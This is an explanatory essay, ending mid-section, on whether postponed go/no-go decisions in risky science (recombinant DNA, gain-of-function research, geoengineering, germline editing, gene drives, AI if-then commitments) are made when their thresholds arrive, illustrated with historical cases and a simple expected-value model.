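# Do postponed go or no-go decisions in science get made when the threshold arrives?

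## What it means to postpone a go or no-go decision

When scientists and governments see a possible danger in a new line of work, they often postpone the choice to approve or forbid it until a stated condition is met, such as a test result, a new capability, a level of risk or a date. A choice openly postponed in this way is a deferred decision, and the condition that should force it is its threshold. The best-known example is a letter to the journal *Science*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to hold off two types of gene-splicing experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed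 it. Researchers and officials have since deferred decisions about dangerous viruses, schemes to cool the climate and the editing of human embryos. Since 2023, several AI companies have also promised to hold back models that reach certain capabilities.

The usefulness of postponing a decision depends on how likely someone is to make it later. Business experience gives some reason to doubt that they will. The University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4* summarises a survey of 105 business units on how firms develop new products. Some firms claimed to have go or no-go checkpoints, but these were mostly progress reviews, and the firms rarely stopped a project. A postponed decision about a pathogen or the climate can likewise go unmade without anyone choosing to abandon it.

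### The four main sciences

In recombinant DNA technology, scientists use enzymes to isolate and join pieces of DNA, often from different species, then grow copies inside bacteria or yeast (NHGRI, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, a US government reference page). In the 1970s scientists feared that *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, might pick up genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumours and spread them through the population.

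Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The contested kind makes an infectious agent more harmful or easier to transmit, and US officials call it "dangerous" in a definition that the University of Maine quotes. Critics fear that a laboratory accident would expose the public to such a strain, or that someone would misuse the published details. Both concerns appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security*.

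Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), would reflect more sunlight back into space, masking the warming from greenhouse gases without removing its cause, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*. In a University of Exeter account, scientists who worked on the report warn of large unwanted changes in regional climates if governments deploy SRM without coordination. Others fear rapid warming if deployment suddenly stopped.

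Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos, so any resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), an international commission listed the technical dangers, including unintended DNA changes and embryos in which only some cells carry the edit. The commission left the wider ethical objections to public debate.

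### The parts of a deferral

Anyone who postpones a decision has several things to settle, and few real deferrals settle them all. They need a threshold, someone to judge whether it has arrived, and some idea of what evidence that judge will accept. They also need someone to make the decision afterwards, often a different body from the judge, and a default in case the threshold arrives and nobody decides. They may also need a deadline.

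The 1974 letter is a useful example because it is short and its gaps are easy to see. Berg and colleagues set two alternative thresholds for ending the pause. Somebody had to either evaluate the hazards better or develop adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, so good containment would be enough even if the hazard was still unknown. The end of the letter states the condition more loosely, asking colleagues to wait for attempts at evaluation and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". An inconclusive study might meet that wording and fail the earlier one. Berg and colleagues proposed a programme of experiments under a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to provide evidence. They also wanted an international meeting early the next year. They did not name anyone with authority to end the pause, or say what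 should happen if the meeting ended without agreement.

Judging whether a threshold has been met can be separate from deciding whether to go ahead. The 2020 commission on germline editing said no one should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless and until" researchers can reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. But its members left the decision to individual countries and declined to say whether any country should ever permit the practice. If a laboratory met the commission's technical threshold, no government would have to consider the question.

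A threshold based on safety does not resolve a disagreement about principle. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria in diplomacy and science. They found that people who think an activity is wrong in itself tend to treat risk assessment as inadequate or irrelevant, so no safety study will satisfy these opponents.

The default, meaning what happens until the decision is made, gets little attention and may matter most. In May 2025 a White House executive order promised new restrictions on dangerous gain-of-function research within a few months. NIH meanwhile suspended its funding for such work, at least until the new policy took effect. Reason (2025) reported in September that the restrictions had still not come. They came in July 2026, when Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping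 High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, announced a ban on federal support. The government was most of a year late, but in the meantime NIH-funded work was stopped, at least on paper. If the default had been to let the work continue, the same delay would have allowed it.

Drafters can specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. A draft bill on human cloning, in the files of the Clinton White House's Domestic Policy Council, would have let its federal ban expire after five years unless Congress acted, with a report from the national bioethics commission due six months before it expired. The Overshoot Commission, an international panel on the risks of severe warming, instead proposed a moratorium on large-scale SRM with no time limit and two general conditions for ending it, enough knowledge and adequate governance. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023)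 defends this approach by arguing that nobody could spell out such conditions in advance. That may be right, but without a deadline, critics cannot point to a date when the decision became overdue. A commentary in Just Security warns that moratoria are difficult to undo and that people later describe them as stricter than their terms, citing a 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity treaty that was formally a non-binding invitation to governments.

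### Moratoria, stage gates and if-then commitments

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a class of work, voluntary or imposed, with or without an end date. Herzog and Parson place it between consent and prohibition, and note that it can end on a date, on an outside event or by an agreed decision rule. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan distinguishes true pauses from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Such a ban postpones no decision, because nobody intends to revisit it. In *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018) argue that policymakers often overreact by imposing a ban or pause, and so give up the chance for dialogue or fixed-term oversight.

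A stage gate is a checkpoint between phases of a project that the team can pass only by meeting criteria set in advance. The idea comes from product development, where Cooper, in *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System*, puts a "go/kill" decision before each stage. British research funders applied it to SPICE, a solar geoengineering project whose team planned an engineering test in which a balloon would fly one kilometre up with a pipe attached. Stelzer (2020) recounts in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment* that the panel included atmospheric scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group, and that it applied five criteria. The panel accepted that the test was safe and complied with regulations, but these were not enough to pass the gate. It asked for more on the other three criteria, which were clear communication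 of the project's purpose, a review of future uses, and ways to find out what the public thought.

An if-then commitment is a promise to have given safeguards in place if an AI model shows a given capability, and to delay if they are not. In an example from Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance (perhaps above one in ten) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The safeguards must prevent even a determined user from getting such advice out of the model, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal it. Without both, a developer should not release the model or even keep it in storage. Because nobody can test for this capability directly, developers test the model on easier tasks and leave a safety margin.

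| Part | Moratorium | Stage gate | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Often general, such as "enough knowledge"; sometimes a date | Criteria for the next phase | A specified capability |
| Who judges | Often nobody named; otherwise an expert committee | A review panel | The developer, ideally with outside auditors |
| Evidence | Research on the hazard during the pause | What the project team submits | Capability tests |
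| Who decides | The scientists who paused, a funder or a government | The funder or the firm's managers | The developer, who has promised the answer in advance |
| Default | Work stays stopped, unless the halt has an expiry date | The project waits | Work continues until a test result triggers the promise |
| Deadline | Sometimes | The planned start of the next phase | Usually none |

The difference in the row on defaults matters most in practice. Scientists under a moratorium stop first and put off the decision to restart, so if everyone then loses interest, the research doesn't get done. A developer under an if-then commitment keeps working and puts off the decision to stop, so if nobody runs the tests, or nobody agrees on what the results mean, the developer builds the model. The developer may also have reserved the right to drop the commitment. The Carnegie Endowment primer discusses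 "escape clauses" that would allow this if a rival that had made no commitments came close to building a more capable model.

### Five outcomes

Five terms describe what can happen to a postponed decision. *Taken* means that an identifiable body decided the question originally posed. *Eroded* means that the work went ahead through small steps, investment or rivalry, without anyone ever deciding that it should.

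*Redefined* means that someone made the decision, but used a changed threshold or answered a narrower question. Herzog and Parson describe a mild example from the US debate on human cloning, in which an expert panel with a broad mandate on health and ethics framed its report mainly around health risks to cloned people, although opponents mostly objected on other grounds.

A decision is *pre-empted* when a person or group goes ahead before those who postponed it can decide. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this by putting recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy when, by Cook-Deegan's account, the existing guidelines suited clinical experiments poorly. A decision has *lapsed* when the body meant to make it disappeared or never acted, so the default applied.

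One case can fit several of these labels. Cook-Deegan describes how Congress in 1974 barred most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a national commission had made recommendations. The commission made them and the health department turned most of them into regulations, so that decision was taken. But the regulations required an ethics board to review exceptional studies, and the board ceased to exist in 1980 after its budget went to a new presidential commission. Exceptional studies then went without federal funds for years because nobody could rule on them, so the decision on those studies counts as a lapse.

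*Redefined* is the hardest label to apply fairly, since people who learn something ought to change their minds. A change to the threshold counts as legitimate learning only if those responsible made it openly, before the threshold arrived, and because of new evidence about the risk. Otherwise it counts as redefinition. Openness lets outsiders object. Timing matters because, once the threshold has arrived, everyone knows which wording would allow the work to continue. Requiring new evidence about the risk excludes changes made because waiting has become expensive or a competitor has moved.

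The later relaxation of the US recombinant DNA guidelines looks like learning by this test. The guidelines allowed for amendment as researchers gained experience, according to the National Library of Medicine, and within a few years that experience showed the dangers to be minimal. By contrast, a company that raised its limit in the week its new model reached the old limit, and explained that rivals were catching up, would fail on timing and on reasons even if it published the change in full.

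The timing question is strict, perhaps too strict. Good evidence about a danger sometimes appears only once the capability exists, so a late change may be correct. This report still counts it as redefined, because outsiders can't easily tell a late correction from an excuse. None of the five labels indicates whether a decision was right, since a body can decide the original question on time and still get it wrong.

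### The limits of comparing cases

There are few cases to compare. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, law professor Hank Greely tried to count the times scientists had called for a moratorium on their own research pending a meeting to sort out the issues. (Asilomar is the Californian conference centre where the recombinant DNA scientists met in 1975.) He found two, plus some partial examples, and thought these were too few to support any conclusion about effectiveness. Herzog and Parson reached twelve by including diplomatic moratoria, such as those on whaling and nuclear testing, and report that no earlier study had drawn on more than two.

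The sample also favors well-known cases. Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had been enacted, had attracted significant debate and had an adequate literature. This filter is reasonable, but it misses pauses that everyone forgot and work that a laboratory quietly shelved and later resumed, since neither leaves a literature. It is hard to say whether this over-represents public failures or the recombinant DNA moratorium, whose story scientists like to retell, though it might do either.

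No one can know how recombinant DNA research would have gone without the 1974 letter. If the research was always as safe as it later appeared, a careless process would probably have avoided accidents too, so their absence is weak evidence that the pause helped. Laws, minutes and funding notices provide much better evidence of who decided, when, and on which question.

The cases are also less independent than they appear. When nearly 200 experts gathered in 2010 to discuss climate intervention, they met at Asilomar, and some called the event "Asilomar 2.0". Scientists who copy a format also copy its weaknesses, so one flaw in the 1975 model could recur in several fields and be mistaken for several separate findings.

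## The case for postponing until the danger is concrete

People who favour postponing a decision usually begin by arguing that an early ban would give up whatever good the research might do, and that an early approval would risk irreversible harm. If better evidence is coming, a government can allow the safer parts of the work and decide about the rest when it knows more.

Gene drives are a good test of this argument. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a whole wild population. Researchers hope to use drives to stop mosquitoes carrying malaria or to clear invasive mice from islands. But a drive might also get into related species, or remove an animal that others depend on. Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues, in *Technology Governance*, argue that the possible benefits make a ban on the research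 unjustifiable and the possible harms make a quick commitment to using drives unacceptable. They want a route with "checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades".

They had served as members and staff of the committee behind the National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016). The committee found too little evidence to support releasing any gene-drive organism, but enough potential benefit to justify laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. It adapted a five-phase pathway from World Health Organization guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes. In phase 0, researchers write a plan, choose their containment methods and set the thresholds for success before they have any results. Phase 1 is laboratory work, including trials in small cages. Phase 2 is field trials in places the organisms cannot easily leave, such as an island or a large outdoor enclosure. Phase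 3 is a series of open releases, and phase 4 is surveillance afterwards. A project advances only when it meets its criteria, and it may also need approval from regulators and local communities. It can also go back a phase if the results are bad.

The National Academies committee illustrated the thresholds with an imaginary gene drive designed to shrink a pest population. More than 95 per cent of the target species must take up the drive, the population must fall by over 60 per cent within a year of release, and interbreeding with other species in the area must stay below 1 per cent over ten generations. Numbers like these are hard to reinterpret later, which matters because the committee expected people to call for early releases in a perceived crisis. However, most of the thresholds in the example measure whether the drive works and what it costs, so a project could meet them even if nobody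 knew whether the ecosystem can do without the pest. The committee wanted a separate ecological risk assessment to answer that question, and noted that nobody had yet done one for a gene-drive organism. It also found no clear lines of authority among the three US agencies likely to regulate the field, so the pathway is vague about who makes the final decision.

### Option value

Economists' formal version of the argument for waiting comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since the forest might contain something like valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it can still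 clear it later.

If the government has to decide today, it can only compare the average value of each choice and take the better one. If it waits until it learns what the forest is worth, it can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one. Option value (or "quasi-option value") is the extra it expects to gain by choosing after it learns:

option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

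E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first term is the average result of choosing the better option each time, and the second is the average result of always choosing the option that is better on average. The first is never smaller than the second, so option value is never negative.

But waiting has option value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasise in *Quasi-Option Value* that a large enough immediate benefit can justify an irreversible action even when waiting has option value.

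Fisher and Hanemann also answer the economist A. Myrick Freeman's objection that people sometimes learn only by doing the thing itself. An oil company, for example, cannot find out whether there is oil under the seabed without drilling. They accept that in such cases the prospect of learning is a reason to do some of the work now, but reply that scientists can usually study environmental harm without starting the project, as when biologists investigate plants in uncleared rainforest. Gene drives fit neither description neatly. A cage trial can show how a drive spreads among mosquitoes, but not how an ecosystem responds to losing them.

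There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about how to value a forest.

### A worked example

The forest model assumes that the government will make the right choice once it knows the facts. That assumption is disputed for dangerous research, so a useful model has to include the chance that nobody decides.

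Let p be the chance that the work is dangerous, B the benefit if it is safe, and H the harm if it is not. Let q be the chance that someone makes the correct decision when the threshold arrives; if no one does, the default applies. A ban brings neither benefit nor harm, so it is worth 0. If the default is to continue, the work does harm only when it is dangerous and nobody stops it. If the default is to stop, the work brings a benefit only when it is safe and somebody approves it.

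The table uses illustrative values of p = 0.1, B = 1 and H = 100, so the work is probably safe, but if it is not, the harm would be a hundred times the benefit.

| Policy | Expected value | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead now | (1 − p)B − pH | −9.1 | −9.1 |
| Defer, default "continue" | (1 − p)B − p(1 − q)H | −4.1 | 0.4 |
| Defer, default "stop" | q(1 − p)B | 0.45 | 0.86 |

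Deferral with "continue" as the default beats a ban only if q is above 0.91, so a government that fails to act one time in ten would do better to ban the work at the start. If H were 1,000 instead of 100, q would have to exceed 0.991. Deferral with "stop" as the default beats a ban at any q above zero, because a failure to decide forfeits only the benefit. If q were 1, both kinds of deferral would be worth 0.9, which is also the option value because the best choice without waiting is a ban worth nothing.

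The two defaults differ in value by (1 − q) × [(1 − p)B − pH], where the part in square brackets is the value of going ahead now. So "continue" is the better default only if going ahead would already beat a ban on present evidence. With B = 1 and H = 100, this requires the chance of danger, p, to be below about 1 per cent. People who disagree about the default may be disagreeing about p.

The model leaves out at least three things, each of which can change the answer. One is that delay reduces B, because people go on catching malaria while a mosquito trial runs. If the default is "stop", this reduces the advantage of deferral over a ban but doesn't remove it. If the default is "continue", it can remove the advantage. For example, at q = 0.95, deferral becomes worse than a ban once B falls below about 0.56. Delay can also make deferral worse than going ahead when the chance of danger is small.

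The table also treats every failure at the threshold as a failure to decide, but a panel with imperfect evidence might instead approve something dangerous. If it wrongly cleared one dangerous project in ten, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, more than the 0.9 it could gain by approving every safe project. Deferral would then be worse than a ban, even with "stop" as the default.

The model also assumes that no harm comes before the threshold. If a tenth of the harm came earlier, for instance through a laboratory accident, deferral with "continue" as the default would be worth −0.1 even if the work was certain to stop on time. Climate policy has the same problem, because warming and its damage increase while governments wait for better science.

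### Good and poor barriers

If so much depends on q, supporters of deferral need thresholds that people will notice and respect. Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of such thresholds in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*. The group includes two synthetic biologists, a philosopher of science and two ethicists, one of whom is Kaebnick, so its agreement with the gene-drive article is not independent support. It was responding to a call by leading scientists for a ban on mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of natural molecules, and suggests five possible barriers for that field.

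Devaraj and colleagues picture research as a slope with harmless work at the top and disaster at the bottom. A permanent ban could do harm by stopping useful work near the top. They would instead place barriers along the slope. Work above a barrier may proceed, but anyone who reaches it must stop while scientists and the public reassess the benefits and risks.

It should be obvious when someone crosses a good barrier, and the barrier should carry moral weight, so people can see why it is there. Their best example is the line between editing a living patient's body cells and editing the germline. Anyone can understand the difference between changing one existing person and changing that person's descendants. They say this barrier has held for 50 years, which overstates its success, since He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from edited embryos in 2018. But it did create an expectation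 that scientists would stop and think when new tools made embryo editing practical, and He's work was a scandal partly because everyone could see which line he had crossed.

A poor barrier lacks one property or the other. An earlier National Academies report on human gene editing would have allowed editing only for "serious" disease. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness or extreme shortness, so researchers could move from clear cases to doubtful ones without ever plainly crossing the line. Regulators would face a different problem if they used animal intelligence to decide which animals scientists may combine with human cells in an embryo. Even if someone could measure it, intelligence is a continuous scale that gives no reason to stop at rats and not at pigs.

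The theory is more informative about whether people will stop at a barrier than about what they will do next. The group proposes that people ask at each barrier whether it is still justified and, if not, where the next one should be. A clear barrier makes it harder to go ahead without a decision, so it probably raises q. It does less to ensure that the decision is correct, since a body could deliberate at every barrier, decide each time to move it, and still reach the bottom of the slope.

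### Agreement without a forecast

In his 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, Holden Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments also have a political advantage. People who disagree sharply about whether dangerous AI capabilities are close can still make the same promise, such as having safeguards ready if a model can help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. Those who think the capability is imminent expect the promise to produce real safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect it to require little more than some testing.

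Karnofsky also expects the promise to be useful before anyone reaches the threshold. People who design tests can use it to decide what to test for. A company that forecasts when its models will reach the threshold can work backwards and hire enough security staff in time. Governments can watch what works and later turn it into regulation. This is a better argument than the claim that evidence arrives with time, because it includes work developers can do while they wait.

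He had helped develop the idea and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it, but he wrote that if AI progressed quickly, nobody should assume the commitments would be mature enough to contain the risks. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would eventually have to back those promises. He also thought the method didn't suit some harms that build up through many small incidents, because these may be too hard to anticipate and may be better handled as they appear.

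Karnofsky's example meets only half of Devaraj and colleagues' standard for a good barrier. Helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction carries plenty of moral weight, but it is not obvious when a model becomes able to do it. A model that fails a test might pass with different prompting or better tools, and Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule the capability out completely. His safety margin helps, but it also gives a developer who wants to continue more room to argue about how close is too close. Because the default is to continue, this is the version of deferral that needs a high q.

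### The complaint that even a pause costs too much

Some scientists think deferral itself is too cautious. At a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would slow cancer research. "It behooves us to accept some risk", he said, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter that asked for a pause in recombinant DNA experiments and soon regretted it. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". In Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Stanley Cohen, another signatory, complained that the public had never seen scientists take such a precaution and took it as a sign that danger was likely.

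Berg and Singer (1995), who had both helped to lead the cautious side, concede in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the critics turned out to be right about the hazard. Scientists had by then done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The pause also held up promising research, as Grace (2015) observes in *The Asilomar Conference*.

The first reply is that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. Grace notes that people who called for caution did not necessarily think harm was more likely than not, and that a small chance of catastrophe can justify acting. Scientists still disagree about whether those people should have known better in 1975. In the worked example, someone who put the chance of danger at one in ten would prefer a pause whatever the value of q. Someone who put it at one in a thousand would value going ahead at about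 0.9, and would want a pause only if q were also above about 0.9, before counting any losses from delay. Watson's position is reasonable if the risk looked that small at the time, which the later safety record cannot show.

Berg and Singer also reply that early caution earned public trust. As a result, they argue, officials accepted rules that began strict and loosened as evidence came in, and Congress never passed restrictive legislation. David Baltimore, another organiser, likewise says things would have been much worse without the pause.

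This claim is harder to assess, and it comes from people defending their own decision. They also credit the pause with defeating a political threat that its publicity helped to create. By 1978, according to Distillations, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Perhaps the public would have found out anyway and reacted more angrily to scientists who had kept quiet. Berg was less certain while the fight was still on. When a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again.

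## The case that postponed decisions are lost to momentum or changed questions

In the worked example, q, the chance that someone makes the correct decision at the threshold, stayed the same however long everyone waited. Critics of deferral think that waiting lowers q. Some expect erosion, in which money, careers and rivalry gradually make the work impractical to stop. Others expect redefinition, in which a decision is made, but on an easier question than the one that first worried people. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a project might be easy to stop even if nobody ever asks the right question about it.

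### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the erosion argument its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018), and that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

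Even a government that reasons perfectly can end up rightly completing a programme that it should never have begun. Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme costs 10, will bring benefits worth 12, and carries an expected harm of 5 that nobody knows about at the start. A government that knew about the harm would refuse, because 12 − 10 − 5 = −3. But if it learns of the harm only after spending 8, it has just 2 left to pay, and it should continue because finishing is worth 12 − 2 − 5 = 5. Waiting brought better information, but the money already spent had changed the right decision.

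Collingridge drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s, especially nuclear power, pollution and the car. The record since then is less bleak. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road but did eventually clean them up. It also argues that research is easier to control than products already on sale, because public agencies fund much of it, the researchers know one another, and governments can impose moratoria. If so, the risk that a postponed decision is lost should grow as work moves from the laboratory into companies.

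### The mechanisms of erosion

Work can continue because of momentum or because the evidence shows that it is safe, so the fact that it continued doesn't show which. The philosopher James Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, takes the worry about momentum in geoengineering to be that the process leading to deployment won't respond enough to whether anyone has dealt with the moral concerns. On this view, we should ask whether bad news would have stopped the work. The best evidence comes from cases where bad news did arrive, and from the reasons people gave at the time for carrying on.

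Sunk investment keeps projects going partly through the arithmetic above and partly through pride, since people like to justify what they have already spent. Collingridge thought that technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure were the hardest to correct. A budget paper that gave past spending as the reason to continue after a bad safety finding would be evidence of this mechanism. Stronger evidence would be two projects with similar findings, where managers stopped the cheap one and finished the expensive one.

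Careers can have the same effect even when very little money is involved. Albert Lin, a legal scholar whose arguments Andow reviews, warns that even basic and safe research creates a group of scientists who will lobby for development. Issues in Science and Technology's *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research* adds that an institution set up only to study geoengineering would survive only if the idea looked viable. Its staff might therefore overstate the benefits or ignore colleagues who disagreed. The article recommends giving such an institution a wide range of climate strategies to study, so that it can reject one without closing. Researchers' enthusiasm is weak evidence of this effect, because people tend to enter fields they already believe in. It would be stronger evidence if scientists whose jobs depended on a programme judged the same data more favourably than equally expert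 outsiders, or left their unfavourable results unpublished.

A patent gives its owner a financial reason to oppose a halt, and because patents expire, a long pause uses up years in which the owner could have earned money. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) mentions predictions that a patent fight over CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, would decide who received more than a billion dollars in royalties. But a patent filing shows only that someone hopes to profit, and an owner can also use a patent to stop others from using an invention. Evidence of erosion would be patent owners lobbying against a halt and the deciding body giving way without new evidence about the risk.

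Rivalry makes a pause seem to give another firm or country an advantage. Collingridge also thought, according to Genus and Stirling, that competition narrows the options people consider and dulls their critical judgement. Competitors who share a picture of the future try to reach it first and stop exploring alternatives. Speeches about a race are weak evidence that rivalry drove a decision, because a race is a convenient excuse. Stronger evidence would be private records showing that officials still believed the danger was serious but went ahead because of a rival, or an offer to stop if the rival stopped too.

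Small steps can add up even if nobody is greedy or ambitious. Reviewers compare a proposed experiment with the last one they approved, find little extra risk and approve it. After twenty approvals, the work may have gone far beyond anything they would have accepted at the start. Evidence of this would be a series of reviews in which each panel assessed only the latest addition and nobody was responsible for the total. The gene-drive pathway also moves in steps, but its researchers must set their criteria before they have results.

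Collingridge himself recommended small steps. He wanted governments to prefer flexible choices with low fixed costs, so they could reverse mistakes cheaply, and to avoid decisions they could not make incrementally. His advice is compatible with the worry about small steps only if someone checks after each step whether to go back.

Believing that the technology is coming anyway may make all of these pressures harder to resist. *CRISPR as agent* (2018) compares scientists' public statements from the 1970s and 2015. The earlier texts portray scientists as builders who control their tools, while the later ones portray them as carried along by the technology. The article warns that a sense of inevitability discourages the public from taking part. However, a change in metaphors does not show that anyone had lost control.

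Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, denies that research must lead to use. Only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development, and South Africa built a working nuclear bomb and then dismantled it. These examples show that people can resist momentum. But some drugs fail because a regulator judges them unsafe, so the examples are less reassuring about fields without strong regulators. Callies noted that no regulatory body was overseeing geoengineering research, and recommended stage gates, public involvement and a "red team" paid to find faults in the main team's plans.

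Critics can argue for precautions without showing that deployment is inevitable. The political theorist McKinnon argues in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* that people can justify precautions without an exact probability if the possible loss is massive, they understand how it would happen, and the conditions for it are building up. She does not ask for a moratorium on solar geoengineering research, but she wants its rules to include ways to detect lock-in and to slow or stop it. Whether those conditions are building up is an empirical question, and Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, reports that few people have studied how a slide from research to deployment would occur. The mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has good figures for how often they lead to deployment.

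### Who chooses the question

Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha wrote *CRISPR Democracy* after leading biologists, including Berg and Baltimore, called in 2015 for a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. They praise scientists for calling for responsible research, but object that the people who announce a pause also describe the danger. Those people focus on the part they know best, usually a physical hazard, which makes them the obvious people to assess it. They may invite a public dialogue, but experts have already settled its subject and treat anyone who raises something else as failing to understand the science. When the safety assessment is favourable, the work resumes without anyone having decided whether society wants the technology or who should benefit from it.

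Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha use insulin as an example of what this leaves out. Thirty-five years after Genentech produced insulin with recombinant DNA, the drug was still too expensive for some Americans. A study of laboratory containment, however well done, could not have dealt with that problem.

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha made the same argument more bluntly in a Guardian article, which the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery reproduced as *A prudent moratorium on editing our genes*. They call a pause followed by expert risk assessment "an easy recipe for public policy", and say that citizens cannot learn from the technical details of CRISPR whether to edit their descendants. Herzog and Parson had found that safety studies do not satisfy people with moral objections. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha go further, because they think the form of the pause helps to determine which objections are heard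 at all.

Hurlbut especially criticises scientists who treat the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a model, because its participants set aside ethics and the deliberate release of engineered organisms. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the meeting's real legacy is that scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. He thinks this protects their autonomy in the short run but eventually makes people distrust them. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) summarise his democratic objection that technology should be shaped by a shared idea of the public good, and not only by the people who stand to profit from it.

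Many of the organisers of the original Asilomar meeting attended a review meeting 25 years later. Blue and Hogan report that those present no longer thought the format appropriate, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had created conflicts. Meetings since then on synthetic biology, geoengineering, germline editing and AI have nevertheless used versions of it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025) describes how EMBO, a European molecular biology organisation, reshaped the lesson of the original meeting to support its own role as an expert adviser.

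The question can narrow even when everyone acts in good faith and scientists do not seek control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that formal assessments of new technologies have rarely guided decisions in advance, and have often shifted to related questions that are easier to answer. Politicians can also hand the question to experts. According to Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* (2020), US elected representatives have mostly left the governance of genome editing to expert bodies such as the National Academies.

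There is a serious case for narrow questions. Berg believed Asilomar succeeded because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) supports part of this by comparing the original meeting with its fiftieth-anniversary successor. In 1975, scientists promised not to proceed without containment, and the NIH could turn that promise into guidelines the following year. In 2025, 300 people from 25 countries discussed a much wider range of issues and produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10 per cent of participants. The entreaties are requests for other people to act, so regulators have no promise to convert into rules. A broad discussion can easily end without a decision. Making Science Public also criticises both meetings for leaving the public mostly as an audience.

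Baltimore, who chaired the planning of a 2015 international summit on gene editing, would argue that a focused meeting can include moral questions. In *Why We Need a Summit on Human Gene Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016), he explains that his committee left out plants and animals to keep the discussion from becoming too diffuse. It kept the question of when, "if ever", people will want to edit the human genome, which at least allows the answer "never".

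It also matters when the question was narrowed. If the people who called a pause asked only about safety, a ruling on safety answers their question, and the critics' objection is that they should have asked a different one at the start. To establish that the question was redefined, a historian has to show that the original call, or the instructions to the deciding body, included a wider question that was later dropped.

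### Deciding early and openly

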